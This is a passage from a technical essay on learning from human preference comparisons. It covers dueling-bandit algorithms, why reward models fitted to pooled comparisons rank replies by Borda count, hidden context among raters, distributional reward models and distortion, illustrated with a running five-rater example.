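Because of the square root, halving the loss would take about four times as many comparisons if Φ_T were constant, and it takes more because Φ_T grows with T. For linear functions of d features, Φ_T grows like d × log T. For the squared-exponential kernel, a standard choice for smooth functions, it grows like (log T)^(d+1), where d counts the dimensions of context and action together. If we ignore constants, Φ_T/√T for this kernel with d = 2, as in the simulations, falls below 1 only after about 24 million comparisons.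 The theorem shows that the loss eventually vanishes, but it doesn't show why 500 comparisons were enough.

The algorithm also requires B in advance, and B has to be a valid limit for both the reward function and the Borda function. Mehta and colleagues could not derive one limit from the other, so they checked 1,000 random reward functions for each of several problem sizes. With a one-dimensional context and action, the Borda function was smoother than the reward function in 89% of cases, and in larger problems it was smoother every time. Without context, it was smoother in only 16% of cases.

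### The price of random opponents

A random opponent is often a poor reply, and comparing it with a good one may reveal little. The algorithm in *Active Human Feedback Collection via Neural Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Verma, Lin and colleagues, 2025) therefore chooses both actions. It pairs the action that a neural network currently rates highest with one that could plausibly be better and that differs from it in ways the data have not yet covered. The upper bound on its worst-case loss also shrinks as 1/√T, but with a smaller factor in front.

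In simulations with ten actions per context, their algorithm had a lower worst-case loss than AE-Borda on two of three reward functions and a lower average loss on all three. However, results against a chosen opponent no longer average to the Borda score, so the method relies on the Bradley–Terry model to interpret them. The simulated raters followed that model exactly.

Random opponents are more costly still if losses during learning matter, for example when a website tests recommendations on its customers. Researchers then measure *regret*, the total shortfall over all the comparisons. Wu and colleagues count both actions:

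regret = sum over comparisons of ( 2 × best Borda score − score of first action − score of second action )

If regret counted only the first action, the reduction would give a regret of order √T. But Borda scores average 0.5, so a random opponent scores below the winner by a fixed amount on average, however much the learner knows. For the five raters, B's score is 0.63 (including its comparison with itself), so always comparing B with a random reply would add 0.13 to the regret per comparison, or about 13,000 over 100,000 comparisons.

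Wu and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid this problem entirely. They describe each pair of actions by d features and construct a case in which half the actions are good and half are bad. Any two good actions beat each other exactly half the time, so comparing them gives no information about which is best. Good actions beat bad ones about 75% of the time, and the best action beats them slightly more often than the other good actions do. The learner therefore has to keep comparing actions with bad ones, and each such comparison adds at least 0.25 to its regret. In an ordinary bandit problem, a learner can discard bad actions early and explore among the good ones with little regret.

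If the learner uses N of its T comparisons to explore, each adds a constant amount of regret, and the estimated scores have errors of about 1/√N. Using the apparent winner for the remaining comparisons then adds regret of about T/√N. The total regret is smallest when N is of order T^(2/3), and it is then also of order T^(2/3). For a million comparisons, T^(2/3) is 10,000, while √T is 1,000. With the features included, the lower bound is of order d^(2/3) × T^(2/3). A simple algorithm that explores first and afterwards compares the apparent winner with itself comes close to this bound.

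For K separate actions without features, *Best-of-Both-Worlds Multi-Dueling Bandits* (2026) proves a corresponding lower bound of order K^(1/3) × T^(2/3) when preferences can change over time. If preferences are fixed, the paper shows that regret must grow at least like log T divided by the square of each action's gap to the winner, so resolving near-ties adds a lot of regret.

Wu and colleagues' difficult case can't arise if one reward function explains all the choices, because the best action would then beat the other good ones more than half the time. Comparing good actions with each other would then be informative, and Wu and colleagues note that existing algorithms achieve a regret of order d√T. The extra regret in their setting comes from not assuming a single reward function. A developer who only pays raters to label replies can ignore this extra regret, since a bad reply costs no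 more to label than a good one.

### From lists of actions to language models

For language models, Mehta and colleagues draw each reply's opponents from the reference policy instead of using random strings of text, which any fluent reply would beat. However, the choice of opponents can change the winner when raters disagree.

The version for text, AE-Borda-DPO, works in batches. It takes 96 prompts and generates several replies to each, some from the model being trained and some from the reference policy. It calculates upper and lower bounds on the Borda scores of the model's own replies and keeps the 32 prompts with the largest gaps between the bounds. For each of these prompts, it requests a comparison between the model's reply with the highest upper bound and a random reply from the reference policy. It then uses the results directly in a DPO update.

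The bounds come from *dropout*, which switches off random parts of a network. Mehta and colleagues run the model several times with a different 5% of one layer's units switched off. If a reply's probability varies a lot between runs, they treat the model as uncertain about it. They tested this on 20,560 clues from the quiz show Jeopardy!, and the probabilities of wrong answers varied the most.

The theorem doesn't cover AE-Borda-DPO, which calculates Borda scores from the rewards implied by DPO. AE-Borda needs a random opponent because it averages raw wins. DPO would work with comparisons against any opponent, but it assumes the Bradley–Terry model.

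Mehta and colleagues trained GPT-2, Pythia-2.8B and Llama-3-8B on four datasets, in eight model-dataset combinations. Two of the datasets already existed, one of conversations that test helpfulness and harmlessness and one of Reddit posts. They made the other two, one of requests for haikus and one of Jeopardy! questions. GPT-4o-mini stood in for the raters, and GPT-4o judged the trained models' replies against those of the starting model.

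With limited labels, their methods improved performance by up to just over 13% compared with the baselines. The advantage over choosing prompts and replies at random appeared mainly late in training. They describe the results as somewhat noisy because they could run each experiment only a few times. These tests compared the methods only with fully random selection, so we can't tell whether the gain came from the choice of prompts, the optimistic replies or the opponents. The labeller and the judge were also closely related models, which may share preferences that people don't have.

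On Jeopardy!, the labels ranked a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. Win rates hardly improved, as expected for trivia that can't be deduced from other trivia. AE-Borda-DPO learned to abstain more often than the baseline on questions it would have got wrong, but still rarely abstained.

### Does choosing comparisons help?

Later methods for language models mostly estimate rewards rather than Borda scores, so they test the active choice of comparisons but not the reduction. The largest gain comes from *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026), which generates 16 replies to each prompt and uses 100 small networks to predict the winner of every possible pair. Raters then compare the pair on which the predictions differ most. For a question about a sentence's sentiment, this rule selected the pair "positive" and "Neutral"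 rather than "Positive." and "Positive sentiment."

With fewer than 20,000 labels, the paper's 9-billion-parameter model matched one trained with standard RLHF on 200,000. Part of this tenfold reduction comes from updating the model as labels arrive, whereas standard RLHF took all its replies from the starting model. A reward model and the Bradley–Terry formula simulated the raters. The thousandfold reduction the paper reports at a million labels is an extrapolation.

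Selecting comparisons by uncertainty works less well when they train the policy directly. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) had 30 language models answer each prompt, used various rules to select one pair of replies per prompt, and trained an 8-billion-parameter model on the selected pairs. The table shows the gains over the untrained model, first the average across four benchmarks after DPO, then the gain for a separate reward model.

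| Rule for choosing a pair | DPO, four benchmarks | Reward model, RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Random | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| Most uncertain result (InfoMax) | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Two replies that could each be best (DTS) | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| Possible best against possible worst (DRTS) | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| Largest plausible gap in quality (DeltaUCB) | +0.120 | +0.339 |

DTS, a standard dueling-bandit algorithm, found good replies, but DPO learns little from a comparison between two good replies. Rules designed to pick pairs with a large gap in quality did better with 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons than random selection did with 60,000.

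These results are compatible with those of Asghari and colleagues, who use uncertain comparisons to train a reward model. That model then supplies pairs of high-scoring and low-scoring replies for updating the policy. AE-Borda-DPO has no separate reward model, but it pairs an optimistic reply with one from the starting model, which may produce useful gaps between the two replies as training proceeds.

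Choosing pairs with large gaps doesn't always help either. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested a method that picks prompts on which the model's replies are unpredictable, then picks the pairs of replies with the largest gap in implied reward. Across several models of up to 7 billion parameters, the method did not consistently beat random pairs on win rate, and each cycle took about 20 times as long. Its clearest benefit was for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, where random selection sometimes made general ability collapse and this method did not.

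The difference probably arises because Melikidze and colleagues could pair replies from strong and weak models, while Oh and colleagues had only replies from the model in training, which are likely to be similar in quality. Oh and colleagues tested only one active method, so their result doesn't rule out gains from AE-Borda-DPO or from Asghari and colleagues' rule.

*AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026) returns to the choice of prompts. Several reward models each vote for the best of 20 replies, and the labeller sees only the prompts on which the votes are split. The reward models label the rest. This resembles AE-Borda's rule because it selects prompts by uncertainty about the best reply rather than about replies in general. With the same number of labels, AERO achieved higher win rates than three other methods on models with 1 and 1.5 billion parameters.

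AERO also discards any pair for which the reward models predict a close result, roughly a win probability between 0.29 and 0.71, on the grounds that such comparisons are inherently ambiguous. This did no harm in tests where a single reward model acted as the labeller. With the five raters, if the reward models had learned the true win probabilities, AERO would discard A against B and A against C, which both split 3 to 2. Only B against C would remain, so reply A would never appear in the training data, although three of the five raters rank it first. The raters disagree about the discarded comparisons, but none of them finds either one ambiguous.

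## Why a reward model fitted to pooled comparisons ranks by Borda count

Ordinary reward-model training would use every comparison from the five raters who ranked replies A, B and C, but not which rater made each one. The pooled data would show that A beat B in 60% of their comparisons, but not that three raters always choose A and the other two always choose B. Training still has to produce one reward for each reply, so it settles the disagreement by a rule that nobody chose.

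### Hidden context

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, identified the rule. They treat the identity of the rater as one example of *hidden context*, which is anything that affects a judgement but isn't an input to the reward model. If z is the hidden context, an action has a utility u(a, z) that depends on it, and the action with the higher utility wins. The win probability in the pooled data is then

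f(a, b) = probability, over hidden contexts z, that u(a, z) is higher than u(b, z)

with ties counting as half a win. (The prompt x is the same throughout, so it is left out here.)

The variable z can represent many things besides a rater's identity. It can be information that raters have but the model isn't given, such as the date. It can also be the instructions raters followed, if developers combine comparisons made under different ones, or random error. If z is the normally distributed noise in one person's impressions, the formula gives the Thurstone model.

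Raters received different instructions for different parts of HH-RLHF, a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic. In one part, they chose the more helpful reply, and in the other, the less harmful one. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each kind of label separately and on both together, then tested them on 187 pairs of replies to jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. Each pair contained one safe and one harmful reply.

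| Training labels | Harmful reply gets the higher reward | Agreement with raters on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The experiment exaggerates the problem in the original dataset. Most of the harmlessness labels in that dataset were for prompts designed to provoke harmful replies, so a model could infer from the prompt which instructions the raters had followed. To remove this clue, Siththaranjan and colleagues had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data under the opposite instructions. The results therefore show the effect hidden context can have when the prompt doesn't reveal it.

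They also proposed detecting hidden context by training the reward model to give each reply a distribution of rewards instead of one number. In one version of this method, differences between replies accounted for 89% of the variation in reward for helpfulness labels and 77% for harmlessness labels, but only 53% for the two combined. When replies were judged by the bottom 1% of their distributions, the share of harmful replies that the model preferred fell to 13.4% in the best version, while agreement on helpfulness fell only to 66.2%.

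### The theorem and its proof

Theorem 3.1 in the paper states that a reward model that minimises the Bradley–Terry loss on pooled comparisons gives a higher reward to action a than to action b exactly when a has the higher Borda score. This holds even if the raters' choices don't follow the Bradley–Terry model or any other model with a single reward function.

To see why, suppose that raters compare every pair of n actions equally often. For one pair, with d = r(a) − r(b), the average comparison loss is

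−f(a, b) × log σ(d) − (1 − f(a, b)) × log(1 − σ(d))

If we raise r(a) slightly, this loss changes at the rate σ(d) − f(a, b), which is the predicted win probability minus the observed one. At the minimum of the total loss, the changes from all of a's comparisons must cancel out, so

sum of σ( r(a) − r(b) ) over rivals b = sum of f(a, b) over rivals b

An action's predicted wins therefore match its observed wins in total, though not necessarily against each rival. Now add ½ to both sides for the action's comparison with itself. The right side becomes n times a's Borda score. The left side becomes G( r(a) ), where

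G(t) = sum of σ( t − r(b) ) over all actions b

G is the same increasing function of t for every action, so one action has a higher fitted reward than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score. The earlier proof that Borda scores rank actions by true reward used almost the same function, but it assumed that one reward function explained every choice. This proof doesn't need that assumption, because the fitting procedure makes the totals match.

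The theorem also holds with *regularisation*, a penalty of λ/2 times the sum of the squared rewards that keeps the rewards from growing too large. The penalty adds λ × r(a) to the left side of the equation, so predicted and observed wins no longer match exactly. But G(t) + λt still rises with t, so the ranking stays the same. Regularisation also guarantees that a best fit exists, even when one action wins every comparison.

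The equation is simple because the link function is logistic. With the Gaussian link, the weight on each error depends on the reward gap, so the totals don't have to match and the Borda order isn't guaranteed.

Rajkumar and Agarwal (2014) had already proved, in *A Statistical Convergence Perspective of Algorithms for Rank Aggregation from Pairwise Data*, that the Borda count and a Bradley–Terry fit both recover the best ranking under a "low-noise" condition, which is weaker than assuming the Bradley–Terry model. Roughly, this means that if most people prefer one item to another, that item also wins more often on average. They described the Bradley–Terry result as the more surprising one. The five raters' preferences violate the condition, since most of them prefer A to B but B wins more often. Siththaranjan and colleagues' theorem covers such cases too.

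The theorem was checked in a simulation where the options were the numbers from 0 to 1. Each option below 0.8 had a utility equal to its number. For higher options, a hidden coin toss made the utility either twice the number or zero. Option 1 therefore had the highest average utility, but its Borda score was only 0.55, the same as option 0.45's. Options just below 0.8 scored almost 0.9. Standard training produced rewards that closely followed the Borda scores, not the average utilities.

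### The fit for the five raters

With A's reward set to 0, the rewards that best fit the five raters' choices are about 0.31 for B and −1.24 for C. The table compares the win probabilities these rewards imply with the actual choices.

| Comparison | Observed | Predicted |
|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| A beats C | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| B beats C | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| A's total | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| B's total | 1.40 | 1.40 |
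| C's total | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The totals match, but the model predicts that B beats A 58% of the time, when the actual rate is 40%. Collecting more comparisons from the same raters would not correct this. To predict the 40% accurately, the model would have to give A a higher reward than B, and the errors on the other two pairs would then raise the total loss.

The three errors are all about 18 percentage points. They have to be equal, because each option's errors against the other two must cancel out. The model predicts too few wins for A over B, for B over C and for C over A. These form a cycle, which no set of rewards can reproduce.

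### Unequal comparisons and different raters

The theorem assumes that raters compare all pairs equally often. If a single reward function explained every choice, violating this assumption would only make some estimates less precise, but when raters disagree, violating it can change the winner. If the five raters compare A with B exactly twice as often as they compare each of the other pairs, the best fit gives A and B equal rewards. If they compare A with B more often than that, A comes first. In every case, C comes last.

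If both replies in each pair come independently from the same source, such as one language model, the fit still ranks replies by Borda score, but the scores are measured against opponents from that source. This is because a reply's own probability affects all its comparisons equally and cancels out of its equation. In the case where A and B tie, the source produces A 40% of the time, B 40% and C 20%, and both A and B score 0.56 against its replies.

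Developers often choose pairs in other ways. *Aggregation*, a chapter of a Stanford textbook on learning from human preferences, notes that they may oversample long or controversial replies. They may also send different pairs to different groups of raters. If only the first three of the five raters judged A against B, A would win all of those comparisons and come first overall. The reward model would still rank replies by their average wins in the data, but those averages would differ from the whole group's Borda scores.

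Methods for choosing informative comparisons can cause the same problem. A rule that selects pairs with large gaps in quality gives different replies different opponents, and AERO's rule of discarding close comparisons would remove both of A's. Such methods may still improve a model, but the model's ranking is no longer guaranteed to match the raters' Borda count.

### One label for each pair

The theorem also assumes unlimited data, so that the observed shares equal the true win probabilities. With a fixed number of comparisons for each pair, the proof still works, but the fitted model ranks by the Borda count of the sample.

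Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, consider the smallest possible sample, in which one person labels each pair. They think this is realistic because a second label would double the cost. Every observed share is then 0 or 1, so a reply's total is simply the number of rivals it beat. The Borda count of such data is the same as Copeland's rule. If one reply wins all its comparisons, it comes first, and if the labels form a consistent ranking, the fit reproduces it. (Both results need a little regularisation.)

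Xiao and colleagues use this result to explain why RLHF works well in practice, although the Borda count can put a Condorcet winner second. But their theorem defines the Condorcet winner by the recorded labels, so it may not be the reply that most people prefer. Suppose that for each pair, we record the choice of one of the five raters, picked at random. A wins both its comparisons and comes first 36% of the time. B comes first 40% of the time. In the other 24% of cases, the labels form a cycle and all three replies get the same reward. So A comes first less often than B, even though A is the Condorcet winner among the five raters.

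With one label per pair, a 60% majority for A appears in the data as either a unanimous win or a unanimous defeat. If a developer collects single labels on hundreds of similar prompts and the network treats them as the same, the shares return to about 60% and the fit again puts B first. Xiao and colleagues' result therefore depends on the network keeping every pair separate, which would also prevent it from learning anything about new prompts. Developers who want the fit to follow majorities could collect several votes on each pair and train on the majority verdict.

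The labels in InstructGPT, Xiao and colleagues' main example, were less independent than this. Each contractor ranked several replies to a prompt at once, so all the comparisons in a ranking came from one person, and a reward model fitted to that prompt alone would reproduce that person's ranking. If that person were drawn at random from the five raters, A would come first 60% of the time.

### Reward models with limited freedom

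The last assumption is that the reward model can give any reward to any action. A real reward model turns the prompt and reply into a list of numbers, called a *representation*, and calculates the reward from it. Two replies with the same representation must therefore get the same reward. If the model is otherwise unrestricted, the fit ranks groups of replies that share a representation by their average Borda score. If B and C have the same representation, their scores of 0.63 and 0.30 average 0.47, which is below A's 0.57, so A ranks first.

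In *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) divide a reward model's avoidable loss into two parts. One comes from treating different replies as the same, and the other from preferences that no single reward function can explain, such as cycles. A more detailed representation reduces the first part but can increase the second, because it makes more of the raters' disagreements visible. In their experiments, which included data on jokes, sushi and chatbot replies, the total was often lowest for a representation of intermediate size. The extra loss with a more detailed representation must come from limited data or imperfect training, because a model that uses one could still assign the same rewards as a model with a simpler representation.

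A model may also be unable to rank replies in every order even when it gives each one a different reward. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies *linear* reward models, which multiply each feature of a reply by a weight and add up the results. Fitting the weights makes one predicted total match the observed total for each feature, where the total is the sum of every reply's wins multiplied by its value for that feature. The predicted and observed wins for an individual reply can still differ. With two features, only two totals have to match, however many replies there are.

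Ge and colleagues proved that a linear model fitted with the Bradley–Terry loss can violate two basic principles of voting theory, even if every rater gives a complete ranking:

- *Pareto optimality*: if everyone prefers one option to another, it should rank higher.
- *Pairwise majority consistency*: if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, and the model can express it, the fit should return that ranking.

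The same holds for many other convex loss functions, so replacing the logistic curve would not solve the problem. Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia had earlier found violations of the second principle without assuming a linear model, but their examples needed some pairs to be compared more often than others.

Ge and colleagues' proof uses six options with two features each. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives a version with specific numbers:

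| Option | First feature | Second feature |
|---|---|---|
| P | 2 | 1 |
| P′ | 1.99 | 1 |
| Q | 1 | 1 |
| Q′ | 0.99 | 1 |
| R | 0 | 0 |
| R′ | −0.01 | 0.02 |

Sixty percent of the voters value both features equally, and the other 40% dislike the first feature and ignore the second. Both groups give R′ a value of 0.01 and R a value of 0, so everyone prefers R′. But a linear model fitted to their rankings has weights of about 0.26 for the first feature and 0.02 for the second, which gives R′ a reward of −0.002 and ranks it below R. The weights depend mainly on the large differences between the P, Q and R options, where the voters split 60 to 40. The one pair everyone agrees on has very similar features, so it has little influence on the weights.

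An unrestricted fit can't make this mistake. Anyone who prefers R to a third option also prefers R′ to that option, so R′ wins at least as many comparisons as R against every other option, and it also beats R. The second violation is less informative because the Borda count itself violates pairwise majority consistency. Majorities of the five raters rank the options A, B, C, while the unrestricted fit ranks them B, A, C.

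Ge and colleagues don't estimate how often linear models violate Pareto optimality or how much harm results. In this example the harm is tiny, since R and R′ are almost identical. They also treat the features as fixed, whereas developers usually train a reward model's features along with its weights. The theorem shows that the Borda count's guarantees don't automatically extend to restricted reward models, but it isn't evidence that real reward models often contradict unanimous raters.

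### The same result for DPO

DPO has no separate reward model, but its loss has the same form as a reward model's, with β × log( π(a)/π_ref(a) ) in place of the reward. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that the ratio π(a)/π_ref(a) therefore ranks replies by their Borda scores. The result requires unlimited data, a policy that can give each reply any probability, and replies drawn from a common source, which supplies the opponents for the Borda score. A real network's limits can change the ranking, as they can for a reward model.

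As Halpern and colleagues point out, the outcome still depends on the reference policy, so the Borda winner may not become the most likely reply. Suppose the reference policy produces A, B and C with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. With β = 1 and the fitted rewards above, the new probabilities are 52%, 42% and 6%. B, the Borda winner, becomes 41% more likely and A only 4% more likely, but A remains the most likely reply.

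The textbook chapter incorrectly states that DPO increases each reply's probability in proportion to its Borda score. Only the order is the same. B's Borda score is about 1.1 times A's, but its probability ratio is 1.36 times A's with β = 1 and 1.84 times with β = 0.5. The link to the Borda count holds even if the raters' preferences don't fit the Bradley–Terry model, contrary to what the chapter states, because the proof needs only the Bradley–Terry loss.

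### How close real training comes

No ordinary training run meets all the assumptions. The assumption about pairs is the easiest to approximate, because a developer can draw both replies to each prompt from the same model and assign raters at random. The other two are harder to satisfy together. Most prompts in a typical dataset have one pair of replies with one label. For such a prompt on its own, the theorem implies only that the winning reply gets the higher reward.

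The network can produce a Borda ranking of many replies only if it combines evidence from similar prompts. Suppose a dataset contains a thousand questions about withheld deposits, each with two replies that resemble A, B or C. A network that distinguishes the three types can estimate how often each beats the others. But to do this it must ignore differences within each type, so it can't give every reply its own reward. If it ignores the wrong differences, for example by treating B and C as one type, the winner changes.

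The theorem is therefore more reliable for large differences in Borda score than for small ones. In the five-rater example, C comes last however often raters compare each pair, because every rater prefers B to C and most prefer A to C. B's lead over A is about 0.07, and it disappears if raters compare A with B twice as often as the other pairs or if the network can't distinguish B from C. With one label for each pair, B comes first only 40% of the time.

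## When the Borda winner is not the best on average

A reward model that ranks replies perfectly by Borda score can still lead a chatbot to choose the wrong one. If one reward function explains everyone's choices, the Borda winner has the highest reward. But if people's preferences differ, there may be no such function. Researchers then usually judge a reply by its *average utility*, which is how good the reply is for each person, expressed as a number and averaged over everyone.

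### One set of comparisons, two sets of utilities

The five raters' rankings don't reveal how much each rater cares. Both sets of utilities in the table fit them.

| Reply | Version 1: three raters | Version 1: two raters | Version 1: average | Version 2: three raters | Version 2: two raters | Version 2: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.94 |
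| C | 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

In version 1, three raters value A far above anything else. In version 2, the same three would be almost as happy with B. Each rater's ranking is the same in both versions, so every comparison has the same result, and B wins the Borda count with a score of 0.7. B also has the highest average utility in version 2, but in version 1 its average utility is 1, while the best reply's is 6.

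A rule that chose A would be right in version 1 and wrong in version 2. A is better on average only if the three raters prefer A to B more than two-thirds as strongly as the other two prefer B to A. Knowing which rater made each comparison wouldn't show which is better, because each rater's ranking is also the same in both versions. There is also no limit to the possible loss. If the three raters valued A at 1,000, A would be 600 times as good as B on average.

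Siththaranjan and colleagues prove the general result as their Theorem 3.4. Any algorithm that receives unlimited comparisons from people with hidden differences and outputs one utility for each action, without using randomness, will rank the actions differently from their average utilities for some population. The proof needs only two actions and two equally common kinds of people. Action a has a utility of 0 for everyone. In one population, action b is worth 3 to half the people and −1 to the rest, an average of 1. In another, b is worth 1 to half and −3 to the rest, an average of −1. Half the people prefer b in both populations, so the algorithm must give the same answer for both, and that answer is wrong for at least one of them.

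Whitfill and Slocum's theorem is about a single developer whose priorities differ between prompts. Here, the Borda winner can fail to be the best on average even with one prompt, because preference comparisons don't show how large one person's gain is relative to another's loss.

In version 1, majorities rank the replies A, B, C, which is also their order by average utility, but the Borda count still puts B first. So majorities overruling minorities can't explain the problem here. Siththaranjan and colleagues give a similar example to show that agreement between majorities and averages doesn't guarantee that preference learning will find the best action.

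Scores would solve the problem in principle. If raters reported their utilities and a reward model minimised the squared error, the best-fitting reward for A in version 1 would be the mean of 10, 10, 10, 0 and 0, which is 6. The best fit would be the mean utility for any other hidden context too. But the raters would have to use a common scale, and both the evidence on ratings and the difficulty of pooling amounts of money suggest they often wouldn't.

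### The Borda score as an average percentile

The Borda score is also an average over people, but it averages percentiles instead of utilities. For one rater, the share of opponents that an action beats is the action's percentile in that rater's own ranking. Averaging these percentiles over all the raters gives

Borda score of a = average over people of ( share of actions ranked below a, with ties and a itself counting as half )

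With three replies, a rater's first choice scores 0.83, the second 0.50 and the third 0.17. Reply A gets 0.83 from three raters and 0.17 from two, for an average of 0.57. Reply B gets 0.50 from three and 0.83 from two, for an average of 0.63. These averages are the Borda scores, including each reply's comparison with itself.

Percentiles compress differences at the extremes. If a person's utilities for the possible replies follow a normal distribution, moving a reply from one to two standard deviations above that person's average raises its percentile by nearly 14 points, but moving it from three to four raises it by only about 0.1. A reply that changes someone's life may therefore count for hardly more than one they like a lot.

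Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the danger with an imaginary company whose chatbot helps high-school students apply to college. The company asks its customers whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for students from low-income families. Most customers are well off and would rather see something else, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less. This slightly improves its answers for most users, but poorer students may not learn how they could afford college.

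Suppose 80% of the students are well off and each lose 0.5 utility from reading about the grant, while the other 20% each gain 10. Mentioning the grant then raises average utility by 1.6, but it wins only 20% of comparisons with leaving it out. Here the minority has the most at stake, unlike in version 1 of the five-rater example.

The same compression can protect people. Imagine that one user in a hundred values abusive replies at 1,000, while the other 99 value them at −5 and everyone values ordinary replies at 0. The abusive replies have the higher average utility, at about 5, but they win only 1% of comparisons with ordinary replies. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous. Percentiles also don't change when raters exaggerate how strongly they feel, because claiming to love a reply a hundred times more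 than before doesn't move it up a rater's own ranking.

Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda count as favouring breadth of acceptability over depth of support. It tends to select a compromise that no group strongly objects to, and the usual criticism is that this gives bland replies an advantage over distinctive ones. Whether this is a fault depends on why people have strong preferences. I would want a large utility to count in full when it reflects a student's chance of affording college, but not when it reflects somebody's taste for abuse. Neither comparisons nor an average of utilities would distinguish these cases.

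Average utility is therefore open to dispute as a standard, although it has a well-known defence. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, appeal to a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. If society's preferences obey the axioms of expected utility, and society is indifferent between two options whenever every individual is, then society must maximise a weighted sum of individual utilities. But the theorem doesn't supply the weights. Doubling one person's weight has the same effect as doubling all their utilities, so somebody still has to decide how to compare different people's utilities.

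### When the two rankings agree

Theorem 3.2 of Siththaranjan and colleagues gives conditions under which the Borda order matches the order of average utilities. They concern the *residual*, the difference between one person's utility for a reply and the average utility of that reply. The theorem requires residuals to have the same distribution for every reply and to be independent across replies. Arbitrarily small differences between residuals must also be possible, as they are with normal or uniform distributions.

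Under these conditions, the residuals give neither of two replies an advantage, so the one with the higher average is at least as likely as the other to beat any third reply. It also wins more than half of the direct comparisons between the two, so its Borda score must be higher.

Random mistakes by raters might roughly satisfy the conditions, but real disagreements often won't. A reply that takes a side on abortion divides people more than one that explains how to boil an egg, so the residuals have different spreads. The spreads also differ in version 1 of the five-rater example, where A's residuals are 4 and −6 and B's are all zero. The residuals also aren't independent if people who like one short reply tend to like other short replies.

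The conditions are sufficient but not necessary for the Borda order to match the order of average utilities. They also fail in version 2, where A's residuals are 0.4 and −0.6 and B's are −0.04 and 0.06, yet both orders are B, A, C. A developer who finds that raters disagree more about some replies than others has a reason to check the ranking, but doesn't yet know that it is wrong.

### Predicting a spread of utilities

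Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed *distributional preference learning* to detect hidden context by looking for such disagreement. For each reply, the reward model predicts a distribution of utilities, which is meant to describe how the reply's value varies with the hidden context, not uncertainty from a shortage of data. The distribution should therefore stay wide even with unlimited comparisons.

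In one version, the network outputs a mean m and a variance v for each reply. The predicted probability that a beats b is the probability that a random draw from a's distribution is higher than one from b's:

Φ( ( m(a) − m(b) ) / √( v(a) + v(b) ) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. Training adjusts the means and variances to make the recorded choices as likely as possible. A second version, called *categorical*, gives a probability to each of ten evenly spaced utilities instead of assuming a normal distribution.

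The five raters' choices, which no single set of rewards could reproduce, are easy to fit this way. If A has a mean of 13.7 and a standard deviation of 50, and B and C have means of 1 and 0 and standard deviations of 0.2, the model predicts that A beats B 60% of the time and beats C 61% of the time, and that B almost always beats C. A's large standard deviation correctly reflects the raters' disagreement about it.

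The means are still not average utilities. Both versions of the example produce the same comparisons, so the method produces the same fit for both. That fit gives A the highest mean even in version 2, where B is better. Theorem 3.4 applies to this method as to any other.

A cautious developer can judge each reply by a low point in its distribution instead of its mean. At the 1st percentile, the fitted model gives A about −103, C about −0.5 and B about 0.5. This method therefore ranks B first and A last, although three of the five raters like A best. It penalises divisive replies more heavily than the Borda count does.

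Judging replies by the low end of their score distributions is useful when the divisive replies are harmful. One test prompt asked for a Wikipedia article about the tools needed to cut down a stop sign. The ordinary reward model preferred the article to a refusal. The distributional model also gave the article a higher mean score, but with a wider spread, because helpfulness and harmlessness labels conflict on such replies. The refusal ranked higher when the two were compared by the low end of their distributions.

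The ordinary model preferred the harmful reply in 47 of the 187 test pairs. With this caution, the categorical model did so in only 25, but its accuracy on helpfulness was two points lower. Without caution, it preferred the harmful reply in 60 pairs (32%) and was as accurate on helpfulness as the ordinary model, so predicting a distribution was not enough on its own. Caution also reduced the figure for the version with means and variances, from 57 pairs to 38. With so few pairs, the difference between 38 and 47 could be chance, but the difference between 25 and 47 is harder to attribute to chance.

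The test suits a cautious rule, since the chatbot ought to avoid a reply that does badly under one set of labels. But in version 1 of the five-rater example, a cautious rule would reject the reply with by far the highest average utility. A developer needs some idea of what the raters disagree about before deciding to avoid replies that divide them.

### How much average utility can be lost

Voting theorists measure the cost of working without utilities by a ratio called *distortion*. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, apply it to methods for training language models:

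distortion = highest average utility of any permitted policy / average utility of the trained policy

taking the population for which this ratio is worst. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means that the method may obtain only half the utility available. When people always choose the reply they like better, the distortion of the Borda count has no upper limit, as the five raters show if we keep raising the value of A.

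Gölz and colleagues get finite limits by assuming that people sometimes choose the option they like less. All utilities lie between 0 and 1, and each person follows a Bradley–Terry model based on their own utilities, choosing a over b with probability σ( γ × ( u(a) − u(b) ) ). The number γ measures how consistently people choose. (Gölz and colleagues call it β, but here β already stands for the strength of the KL penalty.) Under this model, somebody who barely prefers A often chooses B, so the pooled comparisons contain some information about how strong people's preferences are.

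This is enough to tell the two versions of the five-rater example apart. We divide all the utilities by 10 so they fall between 0 and 1, and set γ to 4.6, which means a person picks the worst possible reply over the best possible one 1% of the time.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| A beats C | 0.77 | 0.54 |
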